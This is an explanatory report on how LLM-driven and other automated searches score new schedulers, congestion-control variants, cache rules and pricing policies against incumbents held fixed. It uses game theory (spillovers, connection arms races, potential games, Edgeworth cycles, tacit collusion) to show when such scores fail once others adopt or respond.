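# Optimizing new systems against a fixed background of existing ones

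## Scoring a new system against existing ones held fixed

Optimizing a new system against a fixed background of existing ones is a common way to design software that must run alongside other software. An engineer, or increasingly an automated search, looks for a scheduler, network protocol, game-playing program or pricing rule that does better than the one in use. A test scores each attempt while all the other systems behave as they do today. The score is accurate as long as those systems stay the same, but once the new system is in use, their owners may copy it or design something of their own in response.

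In this report, the artifact is the program, rule or strategy that a search produces and someone then uses. The incumbents are the systems already in use that the artifact will meet. The evaluator is the simulator, testbed or scoring function that scores each candidate artifact. The fixed background is the evaluator's representation of the incumbents, which stays the same whatever the candidate does.

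### The search loop

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes the usual pattern as generate, evaluate, select. The search proposes candidates, tests them under a fixed protocol, and keeps a candidate only when its measured outcome justifies the change. In the paper's own design, each variant runs against a frozen copy of its parent with the same random seeds and budget. This is ordinary good practice, because if anything else changed during the test, nobody could attribute a difference in score to the candidate.

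AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write programs, shows the loop in detail (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a starting program and a function h that gives any candidate one or more scores, where higher is better. The controller builds a prompt from an earlier program in a database and a few others included as inspiration. A language model generates edits, and the controller applies them, runs h on the result, and stores the new program with its score in the database for use in later rounds. Qualities that h doesn't measure have no influence on which programs survive, unless the user adds a second check.

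One artifact from this system is a rule that helps assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. For that search, h was a simulator fed with historical snapshots of workloads and machine capacity. The new rule also beat the production rule on more recent data that the search had not used, so Google rolled it out to the entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle on machines that had run out of either memory or processor time.

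Searches of this kind are now cheap. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran ten of them on problems in computer systems, scoring each candidate on a predefined set of workloads. Most took a few hours and cost no more than a few tens of dollars. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that outside firms also use its system, including a logistics company that improved its routing and a payments company that doubled the training speed of a large model. A firm that finds a better rule this way should probably expect that its competitors can run a similar search.

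### What the score establishes

The score is u(a, b), where a is the candidate and b stands for the incumbents. A search with b fixed looks for the candidate that maximizes u(a, b). Game theorists call this candidate a best response to b, meaning the choice that does best for one party given the choices of all the others. The search shows only that the candidate is a best response to b, and only approximately, because no search tries every program. If the incumbents change to b′, the candidate's score becomes u(a, b′), and a high u(a, b) does not guarantee any minimum for that score. The second-best candidate or the old system might do better against b′.

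The Nash equilibrium is a stronger condition, in which each party's choice is a best response to the others' choices. With two parties whose scores are u₁ and u₂, the pair (a, b) is an equilibrium if u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(x, b) for every alternative x open to the first party, and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, y) for every alternative y open to the second. A search against a fixed background tests only the first inequality. There is seldom a reason to expect the second to hold, because the owners of b chose b before a existed.

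None of this matters when the background cannot react. *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026) searches for programs that calculate quantities in particle physics, and keeps the evaluator, the physical target and the objective fixed throughout each run. The physics is the same whichever program computes it, so u(a, b) is the right thing to maximize. The background to Google's job-scheduling rule also seems to react little, if at all. The rule only ranks machines that the existing scheduler has already found able to run the job, and one company operates all of them. People who submit jobs could perhaps learn to request resources differently under the new rule, but the agreement between simulator and fleet gives no sign that they did so to any important degree.

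### Adoption share, total effect and spillover

The background can change even when no rival designs anything. It is enough for more people to use the same artifact. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, set out notation for this case, which they borrow from the statistics of cause and effect. Let p be the adoption share, the fraction of all users or traffic that runs the new artifact. Let μ_T(p) be the average outcome for those who run it (the treated) when the share is p, and μ_C(p) the average outcome for those who still run the incumbent (the controls). Three quantities follow:

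- The treated-minus-untreated difference at share p is τ(p) = μ_T(p) − μ_C(p).
- The total effect is μ_T(1) − μ_C(0), the average outcome when everyone runs the new artifact minus the average outcome when no one does.
- The spillover is s(p) = μ_C(p) − μ_C(0), the change that the new artifact causes for those still running the incumbent.

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns a few percent of its traffic to a new version and compares it with the rest. This estimates τ(p) at a small p, but companies often treat the result as the total effect. They are right to do so if no user's outcome depends on which version other users get, because then all spillovers are zero and τ(p) equals the total effect at every p.

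Without the assumption the two can be far apart, and simple algebra shows where the gap comes from. For any p between 0 and 1,

total effect = τ(p) + s(p) + [μ_T(1) − μ_T(p)].

The second term is the artifact's effect on its neighbors, and the bracket is the change in outcomes for the artifact's own users as others join them. An evaluator with a fixed background makes a slightly different error from an A/B test. It compares a lone candidate with the incumbent in a world without the candidate, which is μ_T(p) − μ_C(0) at a very small p. This difference includes the spillover but omits the bracket.

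### Two connections instead of one

Suppose ten applications share a network link with a capacity of 10 units, divided equally among connections. Each application has one connection and gets 1 unit. If one application opens a second connection, each of the eleven connections carries 10/11 of a unit, so that application gets 1.82 units and the other nine get 0.91 each. An evaluator that holds the other nine fixed at one connection each would correctly report an 82% improvement.

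If k applications use two connections, there are 10 + k connections in all. An application with two gets 20/(10 + k) and an application with one gets 10/(10 + k).

| Applications with two connections | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets | Difference τ(p) | Spillover s(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
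| 9 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.47 |
| 10 | 1.00 | – | – | – |

When some but not all applications use two connections, those that do get exactly twice as much of the link's capacity as those with one. The total effect is still zero because the link's capacity has not increased. At p = 0.1, the three terms of the formula are 0.91, −0.09 and −0.82, which sum to zero.

The applications also perform somewhat worse than the throughput figures suggest. TCP, the protocol that carries most of this traffic, finds its sending rate by speeding up until the network drops packets, which it must then resend. Adding more connections to the same link increases these losses.

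Spang and colleagues at Stanford University and Netflix ran this example on real equipment. They connected two Linux servers through a switch with a 10 Gb/s bottleneck and had ten applications transfer bulk data over one or two connections each, using the classic Reno version of TCP. They ran eleven tests, varying the number of applications with two connections from zero to ten. In every mixed test, applications with two connections had 100% higher throughput than the rest, with no difference in retransmissions. When all ten used two connections, average throughput was the same as when all ten used one, but the percentage of retransmitted bytes was 200% higher. Any A/B test on this link would therefore have shown a large throughput gain and missed the increase in retransmissions, because both groups' packets waited in the same queue and congestion affected both equally.

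When nine of the ten applications used two connections, the last holdout lost 25% of its throughput, whereas an equal split among connections predicts a 47% loss. The 25% figure is also hard to reconcile with the reported doubling. If the link is full and the holdout gets 0.75 of its original throughput, the other nine get only 1.03 times theirs on average, or 37% more than the holdout. At least one of the two reported figures must be imprecise when nine applications use two connections. The comparison between all applications using one connection and all using two does not depend on either figure.

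### Why nobody stops at two

When all ten applications have two connections, each gets 1 again, and the choice for each is much the same as before. An application that added a third connection would have 3 of 21 connections and get 1.43, while each of the others would drop to 0.95. An application that went back to one connection would get 0.53. In general, if the others have N connections in total, an application with x connections gets 10·x/(x + N), which rises with x whatever N is.

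*TCP Connection Game* (Zhang, Towsley and Gong, 2005) proved the corresponding result for users at different distances from the link who care only about how much data gets through. In the only equilibrium, every user opens the maximum number of connections allowed. The paper measures waste by the total rate at which users must send to keep the link full, including lost packets. That rate is lowest when everyone has one connection, and it grows without limit relative to this best case as the permitted maximum rises. The network would therefore end up in the most wasteful arrangement allowed even if each user's search correctly found the best response to the others at every step.

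Internet engineers had seen the danger in practice early on. Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, a document of the Internet's main standards body, noted that some web browsers had opened several connections to the same place for speed, and warned of "a spiral of increasingly aggressive web browsers". The HTTP standard of the time advised browsers to keep no more than two connections to any server. In a message to the HTTP mailing list, Mark Nottingham described websites that spread their files over several hosts just to get around this limit, and proposed raising it to six or eight. Another of his messages contains replacement wording for the standard that sets no maximum, on the ground that a specific limit had been impractical for many applications. The pressure that the arithmetic predicts was evidently real, but these documents do not show how much congestion it caused.

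### Two different problems

People who build such searches already guard against two ways a score can mislead. The problem of a fixed background is different from both, though it is easy to mistake it for one of them.

The first is overfitting, where a candidate does well on the particular inputs in the test but badly on others of the same kind. The standard safeguard is to hold some inputs back. *HeurEvo* (2026), which searches for programs that solve mathematical optimization problems under time limits, picks the winner by its score on a validation set and then runs it once on a separate test set. Google checked its scheduling rule on unseen data for the same purpose. But fresh inputs come from the same background as the old ones. If the other nine applications still used one connection each, an experimenter could test the two-connection application on a thousand new traffic patterns and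 find the advantage every time.

The other familiar problem is a simulator that models the machine badly. Cheng and colleagues point out that for complex systems such as operating systems and databases, it is hard to build simulators that are accurate and take little compute. The natural remedy is to test on the real system. The laboratory link was a real system, with real servers, a real switch and the TCP code that Linux ships. A test in which one application in ten used two connections still gave the wrong answer about what would happen when all ten did, and a perfect simulator would have reproduced that mistake.

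Both remedies remain necessary, and an artifact can fail in all three ways at once. The fixed-background problem differs from the other two in that the score can be accurate at the time of the test, but using the artifact then makes the score wrong.

### Four outcomes

Once several parties optimize against one another, the result can take four broad forms.

Users may settle into an equilibrium, where none gains by changing its own choice alone. Zhang and colleagues found that if each user incurs a penalty proportional to the data it sends, and all are equally far from the link, there is exactly one equilibrium. With two users, play returns to it after a small disturbance. They suggest that such penalties may partly explain why multiple connections need not bring the Internet to a halt. The equilibrium can still be bad for the network. In one of their two-user examples, each user opens about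 660 connections, although one each would have served the network best.

The parties may instead enter a best-response cycle, in which a sequence of best responses returns to its start without reaching an equilibrium. For example, a second program beats the first, a third beats the second, and the first beats the third. Each new winner beats the program before it, but none beats all the others.

An arms race is a series of improvements by rivals that use up resources and largely cancel out. The move from one connection to two, and from two to three, fits this definition because it uses up capacity on retransmitted packets. An arms race can end in an equilibrium, as this one does if there is a maximum, so the term refers more to the resources used along the way than to where the parties stop.

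The last form is tacit collusion, in which sellers' pricing rules adapt to one another and keep prices above the competitive level, with no agreement or communication. The sellers earn more than they would under competition, at their customers' expense. In the arms race, by contrast, ten applications that all open extra connections harm themselves, so their owners have some reason to look for a way out.

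## What current searches for schedulers and other system software hold fixed

Searches for system software usually score their candidates in the same way. Li and Li (2026), in *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces*, write the score as

J(π) = E_ξ[S(π; ξ)].

Here π is the candidate policy, and ξ stands for the random inputs to a run, such as the arrival times of orders. S is the score from one run, and E_ξ is the average over all possible values of ξ. An evaluator estimates this average from a sample of runs.

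The inputs may vary widely, but their distribution is the same for every candidate. If customers placed different orders because of the policy, ξ would have to come from a distribution that depends on π. A fixed background can therefore include breakdowns and sudden peaks in demand, but not a reaction to the candidate.

How much it matters that a search holds existing systems fixed depends on who could react to the new one. One owner may replace the only scheduler in a system, many users may run copies of the same software that interact with each other, or separate owners may each optimize their own systems on shared infrastructure.

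### One owner replaces the only scheduler

Li and Li study a simulated factory with three production lines, where automated vehicles carry parts between machines. A scheduling policy assigns each product to a line and decides which vehicle goes where and when it charges. After each round, a language model examines the log of the worst run to find the bottleneck, then proposes changes to the policy's code. In the best of five searches, the mean score rose from 62.49 to 78.61 out of 100. The resulting policy beat every conventional policy in the comparison on all 100 sets of random inputs, and it stayed ahead when machines failed at random. The factory has no rival scheduler inside it. The main outside parties are customers, and their simulated orders don't depend on how quickly the factory filled earlier ones.

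In *DSevolve*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further for workshops in which each job can use several machines. They built a library of 400 dispatching rules and trained a neural network to pick one whenever an order arrives or a machine breaks down. The choice takes about a second. On average, this finished all the work sooner than any single rule in the comparison. The scheduler now adapts to its surroundings, which still do not adapt in return.

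*Glia* (Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of cooperating language-model agents that designs software for clusters of GPUs, the processors that run large AI models. The agents designed a router that assigns incoming requests to GPUs in a simulated cluster. The standard router sends each request to the GPU with the shortest queue. The agents found that GPUs were evicting and restarting about 26% of requests, which then took 48.1 seconds on average, compared with 37.4 seconds for the rest. They suspected uneven memory use. Their router reduced mean completion time by a factor of 2.2, and Glia took two hours to match a result that had taken a human expert two weeks. Much of the gain probably came from reducing repeated work, which, like the stranded capacity in Google's data centers, was waste that could be recovered without taking anything from a competitor.

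Even a single owner can have several optimized programs that affect each other. Hamadanian and colleagues also used Glia for the scheduler that groups requests on each GPU and for the program that resizes the cluster. The router that works best with one GPU scheduler may not work best with another.

The same issue arises with caches, which keep some data in fast storage and must discard items when full. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) presents PolicySmith, a system that searches for rules about what to discard. Each of its eight searches scored 500 candidate rules on a single recorded sequence of requests at a fixed cache size, and the language-model fees came to about $7 in total. Each resulting rule matched or beat 14 established ones on the recording used in its search. Results were more mixed on the other recordings in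 the same collections, where the share on which a rule beat all 14 ranged from 14% to 64%.

A replayed recording contains the same requests regardless of what the cache does. This is a fair approximation for one cache, but if two caches stand in a row, the second receives only the requests that the first could not answer, so a new rule in the first changes the input to the second. Dwivedula and colleagues name interactions between synthesized policies as a key direction for research. A single owner of all the parts is well placed to handle these interactions, because the parts serve the same objective and the owner can test them together.

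### The users who submit jobs

Even an owner without rivals has users, and users can respond to a new rule. The scheduling rule that Novikov and colleagues found with AlphaEvolve is short enough to show how. For a given job and machine, let c be the processor capacity that the job requests as a fraction of what the machine has free, and let m be the same fraction for memory. The machine's score is

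−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler favors machines with higher scores, among other considerations. The last two terms add up to the least when c = m. The rule therefore tends to match a job with a machine whose free processors and memory are in the same proportion as the request, so that neither runs out long before the other.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 10 cores and 40 GB free, and machine B has 40 cores and 40 GB free. A scores −2.4 and B scores −4.5, so the job goes to A. If the user asks for 8 cores, A scores −5.25 and B scores −2.4, so the job goes to B and reserves six cores it doesn't need. A user who wants the emptier machine might find this worthwhile, unless the extra cores are expensive.

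Google's simulator could not have revealed such behavior, because its historical snapshots contain requests that people made under the old rule. The best evidence that the effect is small is that the new rule was still recovering 0.7% on average when Novikov and colleagues announced the result in May 2025, after more than a year in production. That was enough time for users to adapt if they had much to gain from it.

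Users elsewhere have gamed such rules. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi et al., 2011), a paper on how to divide several resources among users, describes a search company that gave people dedicated machines only if they could guarantee high utilization. Some users then put infinite loops into their code to raise their utilization. A simulator that replayed jobs from before the requirement would have missed this. The anecdote includes no numbers, so it is evidence that users can game a scheduler but not of how often they do.

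Work on robust heuristics deals with a neighboring problem, which is that a rule with a good average may do badly on particular workloads. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, compare a new rule H′ with an existing rule H through the difference in cost on the same workload I,

Δ(I) = H′(I) − H(I),

where a negative value is an improvement. One of their tasks is to admit requests to a GPU batch of limited capacity. Requests arrive one at a time, larger ones count as more valuable, and the existing rule is first come, first served. Rules that a search optimized for the mean of Δ improved on the existing rule by 29.8% on average, but did worse on 7.5% of request streams. The paper's own method, TAILOR, minimizes the mean of the worst 5% of differences. Its rules improved on the existing one by 12.3% on average and did worse on fewer than 0.01%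 of streams.

If the mean of the worst 5% is negative across the whole workload distribution, the overall mean must be negative too. TAILOR checks this on fresh samples and, when the data support it, certifies the improvement with 99% confidence, as it did in 24 of 35 searches.

But Δ(I) measures the effect of switching only if the same I would arrive under either rule. Users who discovered that the new rule rejects small requests might pad them or combine several into one. H′ would then run on streams from a different distribution, which the certificate does not cover. TAILOR's rules may still be less exposed to this than the others. Optimizing for the mean produced rules that reject many early requests in case better ones arrive, and these did badly when few further requests came. TAILOR's rules limit such early rejections, so they depend less on demand continuing as before. Karimi and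 colleagues tested their rules on later days of real traffic, but the users in that traffic had not been subject to the new rule.

### Many copies of one artifact

Congestion control is the part of a network protocol that decides how fast to send data, and BBR is a widely used algorithm for it. In *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models*, He, Gottipati and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for 3,000 modifications each to the BBR code in MsQuic, Microsoft's implementation of the Internet protocol QUIC. Of the 12,000 modifications, 3,555 compiled.

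The evaluator connects one client to one server over an emulated link, whose capacity follows a recording from a broadband, satellite, 4G or 5G connection. The 204 recordings and two queue sizes give 408 conditions. A candidate's score is its percentage gain in throughput over default BBR minus ten times its percentage increase in delay. The best candidate raised throughput by 27.28% on average and left delay practically unchanged. Tuning five of BBR's existing parameters had achieved 9.66%.

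In all these tests, the client and server have the link to themselves. Other people's traffic is represented only by lower capacity. For example, He and colleagues divide the recorded throughput by eight to imitate busy hours on Starlink. On a real link, other connections would speed up when the candidate slowed down, and might slow down when it sped up.

The 27% must therefore be capacity that default BBR failed to use even without competing traffic. This is a real improvement, and some of it could survive if everyone adopted the new code. But the score hardly separates candidates that might behave quite differently when sharing a link. The best candidates from two of the models, Qwen-2.5-72B and o1-preview, send less when packets are lost. The best one from GPT-4o increases its sending rate in small steps when its estimates indicate spare capacity. All three raised throughput by between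 25% and 28%. On a busy link, the first two might lose bandwidth to other connections while the third took it from them, but a test with a single connection cannot show whether this happens. MsQuic users could add any of the three directly to their copy, so a successful variant might share links with many copies of itself soon after its release.

Cloud computing provides a similar example that involves no network protocol. Providers sell spare machines, called spot instances, at 60% to 90% below the normal price, but can take them back at any time. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, searched for a policy that runs one job as cheaply as possible and still meets its deadline. The evaluator is a simulator that replays records of when spot instances were available, and the search used only 30% of these records to limit overfitting. The best published policy takes any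 available spot instance when the job is behind schedule. The new one watches recent availability and sometimes waits, because setting up a short-lived instance can take more time than the job gains from it. Its cost savings were 7% higher on average. A second search covered several regions and found a policy that cost 26% less than a hand-tuned baseline. When a job is not urgent, this policy looks for cheaper capacity in other regions.

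The availability record is a sound basis for simulating one job on one machine, since a single customer hardly affects a region's spare capacity. But suppose 200 jobs run the same policy and all choose the same region because its record looks stable. If that region has 50 spare machines, 150 jobs get none, although the record showed capacity for each of them. Those jobs may then all move to the next region and incur setup delays that the simulator did not count.

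Copies of an algorithm are easier to test together when one company runs them all. In the extended version of their study, Cheng and colleagues also searched for a congestion-control algorithm for data centers, and in an hour found one that cut queue length by 49% with similar throughput. Those two measures don't show how connections using different algorithms would share a link. But a data center's owner can switch every connection at once, so a test that does the same directly measures performance at an adoption share of 1. Nobody can do this on the public Internet, where old and new algorithms will share links for years.

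### Separate owners on shared infrastructure

None of the gains described so far was measured while another owner was also running a search, but some of these artifacts could be used in that situation. Several businesses that use AlphaEvolve through Google Cloud might well rent machines in the same region, and each could evolve its own policy for spot instances from the availability record. That record would partly reflect the policies the others were running at the time.

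The table groups the artifacts by the people or programs most likely to react.

| Artifact | Search | Held fixed | Who or what could react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduling rule | Novikov and colleagues | Recorded jobs and machine capacity | People who submit jobs |
| GPU admission rule | Karimi and colleagues | Distribution of request streams | People who send requests |
| Request router | Hamadanian and colleagues | Requests in the benchmark | People who send requests; the cluster's other schedulers |
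| Factory policy | Li and Li | Distribution of orders and faults | Customers |
| Dispatching rules | Zhou and colleagues | Distribution of orders and faults | Customers |
| Cache rule | Dwivedula and colleagues | Recorded requests | Other caches of the same owner |
| BBR variant | He and colleagues | Recorded link capacity | Copies of itself; rival algorithms |
| Spot-instance policy | Cheng and colleagues | Recorded availability | Copies of itself; rival customers; the cloud provider |

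### The case for a fixed background

Emulation time is a strong reason to keep the background fixed. He and colleagues needed about a minute to test a candidate under one condition, or nearly seven hours for all 408. Testing 3,555 candidates this way would take roughly 24,000 hours. If each candidate also had to face a rival that a search of the same size had optimized against it, the total would be about 86 million hours. He and colleagues' sampling method cuts emulation time by up to 87.6%, which would still leave more than 10 million hours.

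A fixed background also makes tests repeatable. Li and Li's factory gives the same result whenever the policy and the random inputs are the same, so two policies can face identical conditions. Rivals that learn during the test would add their own randomness, and a candidate might win because its opponent happened to learn badly.

Choosing what to test against is also difficult. Today's systems exist, but a tester who replaces them with imagined successors may prepare for systems that never appear. Preparing for bad cases can also reduce average performance. In the GPU task, TAILOR's rules lost more than half of the average gain in exchange for safety on the worst streams. This tradeoff is not inevitable, since TAILOR's rules also had the better averages on two other tasks, packing virtual machines and placing servers.

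Most importantly, the fixed background is accurate for a small entrant among slow incumbents. An owner with a tiny share of the traffic wants to know what the artifact will gain at that share while everyone else carries on as before, and the evaluator measures this. The application that opened a second connection stood to gain 82% until another application did the same. Searches are cheap to run, and Cheng and colleagues report that setting one up typically takes a researcher between a few hours and a few days. A firm with large computing bills could therefore recover the cost many times over, even if competitors caught up within a month.

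### Where the case stops holding

The argument holds only if the entrant stays small and the incumbents stay slow to respond, and a successful search makes both less likely. Others copy an artifact that does well, particularly if its code is public. Competitors can also respond quickly, because they can run a search as easily as the entrant did. Incumbents were slow in the past partly because experts took weeks or months to design a new algorithm.

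The source of the gain probably matters more than its size. Google measured its 0.7% with the rule running on the whole fleet, so the figure already includes any effects the copies have on each other. A gain from recovering wasted resources can survive full adoption, as this one did. A gain that comes from taking a larger share of a scarce resource, such as link capacity or cheap machines, shrinks as others adopt the same software, and the evaluators for the BBR variants and the spot-instance policy do not measure that loss.

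Cheng and colleagues say that a good evaluator should capture the relevant behavior of the system, cover diverse workloads, and be fast and reliable. An evaluator can meet all of these criteria and still hold every other party fixed.

Dwivedula and colleagues propose running the search again when conditions change. A monitor would detect that a rule's performance has declined and start a new search, while the old rule stays in use until a better one is ready. This should work well against changes in hardware or demand. But if two neighbors on the same infrastructure both do it, they could keep triggering each other's searches. When one installs a new rule, the other's performance may drop, and its monitor then starts a search. The result changes conditions for the first neighbor, whose monitor may start a search as well. This could continue even if each search finds an excellent response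 to the other's latest rule.

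## Theory: when repeated best responses settle, cycle or sustain high prices

When two owners take turns switching to the best response to each other's latest rule, game theorists call the process best-response dynamics. It has to stop in some games and never stops in others, depending mainly on how the owners' payoffs are related, so a better search may not make it stop. Sellers who look further ahead than the next reply may also find ways to keep prices high.

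### Games in which improvement must stop

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined the best-understood favorable case in *Potential Games* (1996). A game has an exact potential if there is a single function P of everyone's choices that changes, whenever one player switches and the others stay put, by exactly as much as that player's payoff:

uᵢ(x, s) − uᵢ(y, s) = P(x, s) − P(y, s).

Here x and y are two choices open to player i, and s stands for the choices of all the others.

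Suppose players move one at a time and switch only when they gain. Every switch then raises P, so no combination of choices can occur twice. If there are finitely many combinations, the players eventually reach one where nobody can gain by switching, which is a Nash equilibrium. The argument works for any improvement, however small, which is useful because real searches rarely find the exact best response.

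Congestion games are the potential games that most closely resemble shared infrastructure. Each player chooses among common resources, and the benefit from a resource depends only on how many players use it. In *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, Rosenthal (1973) proved that every congestion game has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

For example, suppose ten jobs each choose between two cloud regions. With x jobs in region A and y in region B, each job in A waits x minutes and each job in B waits 2y minutes. The potential is (1 + 2 + … + x) + (2 + 4 + … + 2y). Because the potential is a sum of waiting times, it falls whenever a job switches regions to shorten its own wait.

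| Jobs in A | Jobs in B | Wait in A | Wait in B | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | – | 55 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 42 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 40 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 41 |

The first job to leave A cuts its wait from 10 minutes to 2, and the potential falls by 8. The next two movers save 5 minutes and 2 minutes. A fourth would wait 8 minutes instead of 7 if it moved, so it stays, and the jobs settle at seven and three.

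The result depends on the jobs moving one at a time. Suppose all ten start in A. A job that moved to B alone would wait only 2 minutes, but if all ten move together, each waits 20 minutes. A is then empty, so they all move back. Copies of one spot-instance policy that read the same availability record at the same moment could cycle in this way, even though the game has a potential function and an equilibrium.

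Real infrastructure also fits the definition imperfectly. On a network link, it matters which algorithms the other connections use as well as how many there are, so the balance between the algorithms BBR and CUBIC has to be found by experiment. The game in which applications open extra connections is not one of Rosenthal's either, because an application with more connections takes a larger share. Repeated best responses still settle in this game, but at the most wasteful arrangement allowed, so convergence alone does not show that the outcome is good.

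In a weakly acyclic game, every starting point has some sequence of improvements that leads to an equilibrium, but other sequences may cycle forever. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* shows that these are exactly the games in which a suitable scheduler can guarantee convergence by disallowing some moves. The operator of a shared system could perhaps act as this scheduler by controlling who may update and when, if it knew enough about everyone's payoffs.

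### A price game that never settles

Ten buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 10 for it. Two sellers, A and B, have no costs, can each supply 6 units, and charge whole-number prices. Buyers go to the cheaper seller first, and the other seller gets whoever is left. If the prices are equal, each seller serves five buyers.

A seller who charges p therefore earns 6p if the rival's price is higher, 5p if it is equal and 4p if it is lower. Against a rival who charges q, only three prices can be best. The seller can undercut by 1 and earn 6(q − 1), match and earn 5q, or charge 10 and earn 40 from the four remaining buyers.

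- Against 10, undercutting earns 54 and matching earns 50, so the best response is 9.
- Against 9, the three options earn 48, 45 and 40, so the best response is 8.
- Against 8, they earn 42, 40 and 40, so the best response is 7.
- Against 7, they earn 36, 35 and 40, so the best response is 10.

Against anything below 7, the best response is also 10. If A starts at 10 and B moves first, prices run 10, 9, 8, 7, then return to 10 and repeat. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. No pair of whole-number prices is an equilibrium, and the game cannot have a potential, because a series of strict improvements leads back to its starting point.

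Prices return to 10 because each seller's supply is limited. The more expensive seller still keeps four customers, so once the price has fallen to 7, a seller earns more by charging those four 10 each (40 in total) than by undercutting to 6 and selling to six (36). If each seller could serve everyone, the more expensive one would sell nothing, and both would keep undercutting until the price was almost zero.

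With A's price fixed at 10, an automated search for B's price would return 9 and predict a profit of 54. The table shows such predictions over one full cycle.

| Seller that moves | Rival's price | Price chosen | Profit the search predicts | Profit after the rival replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 9 | 54 | 36 |
| A | 9 | 8 | 48 | 32 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 42 | 42 |
| A | 7 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

If every pair of prices lasts equally long, A averages 40 and B averages 43.5. Each would have earned 50 if both had stayed at 10. Every search in the table finds the exact best response and its correct immediate profit, so more computing power or better data about buyers would not help. If both sellers update at the same time instead of taking turns, they go through 10, 9, 8 and 7 together and average 42.5 each.

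### The equilibrium in random prices

Every game with finitely many players and choices has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomize. In an equilibrium of this game, each seller charges 8 with probability 21/41, 9 with probability 4/41 and 10 with probability 16/41. A price of 8 then earns 40 if the rival also charges 8 and 48 otherwise, for an average of 1,800/41, or about 43.9. Prices of 9 and 10 earn the same average. A price of 7 earns 42, and lower prices earn less, so neither seller can gain by changing its strategy if the other doesn't change its own.

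The calculation is neater if prices can vary in arbitrarily small steps. Let F(p) be the probability that the rival charges less than p. A seller who charges p then earns 4p with probability F(p) and 6p otherwise, or 6p − 2pF(p) on average. A seller who charges 10 is almost certainly the more expensive one and earns 40. In equilibrium every price that a seller uses must earn the same, so

6p − 2pF(p) = 40, which gives F(p) = 3 − 20/p.

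F is 0 at p = 20/3 and 1 at p = 10. Each seller therefore draws its price at random between about 6.67 and 10, and earns 40 on average.

Prices keep moving randomly in this equilibrium, and an observer might find the movement hard to distinguish from a cycle. In a cycle, unlike in this equilibrium, a rival can predict the next price and exploit it. Best-response dynamics would not lead the sellers to this equilibrium, because each search returns only a single price and the equilibrium requires a distribution of prices.

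### How the threat of a price war can sustain 10

Both sellers would earn more if they always charged 10, but in a single round each would gain by undercutting the other. If they meet repeatedly, a threat can make undercutting unprofitable. For example, both could charge 10 until one undercuts, then switch permanently to the random prices. The threat is credible because random pricing is itself an equilibrium.

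Let the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. With arbitrarily small price steps, staying at 10 is worth 50 in every round, or 50/(1 − δ) in total. A seller who undercuts by a tiny amount earns almost 60 once and 40 in each later round, which is worth 60 + 40δ/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good if

50 ≥ 60(1 − δ) + 40δ,

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. With whole-number prices, undercutting earns 54 and then 43.9 per round, and the sellers need a discount factor of only about 0.4.

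If a round is a day or a week, almost any business is patient enough to meet this condition. Slow detection is a more realistic obstacle. If the rival takes m rounds to notice and respond, the undercutting seller earns almost 60 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵐ ≥ 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, the threat works only if the rival responds within six rounds. Software that constantly checks competitors' prices therefore makes high prices easier to sustain.

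This is the standard account of tacit collusion, and many economists use the word collusion only when there is such a scheme of reward and punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the folk theorems, which establish that a repeated pricing game can have a great many equilibria of this kind. The theory is therefore weak at prediction. It shows that patient sellers could sustain a price of 10, a price of 9 or many less regular patterns, but not that they will find any of them. Simulations are needed to test whether sellers that learn prices by trial and error do.

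A search against a fixed rival would never stay at 10, because a price of 10 scores 50 and a price of 9 scores 54. This benefits buyers, who pay 8.35 on average in the cycle where the sellers take turns, compared with 10 under tacit collusion. An evaluator that included the rival's punishment would correct the seller's mistake of undercutting, but buyers would then pay more.

### How common cycles are

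In the price cycle, each player responds only to the rival's latest move. An older learning rule called fictitious play uses the whole history. Each player counts how often the opponent has made each choice and plays the best response to those frequencies. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies converge to an equilibrium.

Shapley showed in 1964 that the frequencies don't always settle under fictitious play. In a common version of his game, an imitator and an innovator each choose option 1, 2 or 3. The imitator earns 1 by matching the innovator, and the innovator earns 1 by playing 2 against 1, 3 against 2 or 1 against 3. All other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random and each earns 1/3 on average. Under fictitious play, they typically end up cycling through six combinations and stay at each one longer than at the one before,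 so the frequencies never settle. One of the two earns 1 in each of these combinations, so together they earn more than in equilibrium. In the price game, the sellers earn less in the cycle than with random whole-number prices.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, worked out which cycles are stable, meaning that they survive small disturbances. They studied a continuous version of fictitious play and the replicator dynamic, in which choices that earn more than average become more frequent. A cycle is stable under both or neither, and its stability can be tested efficiently. They also proved that a cycle is stable if no player can gain, at any point on it, by a move that leads off it.

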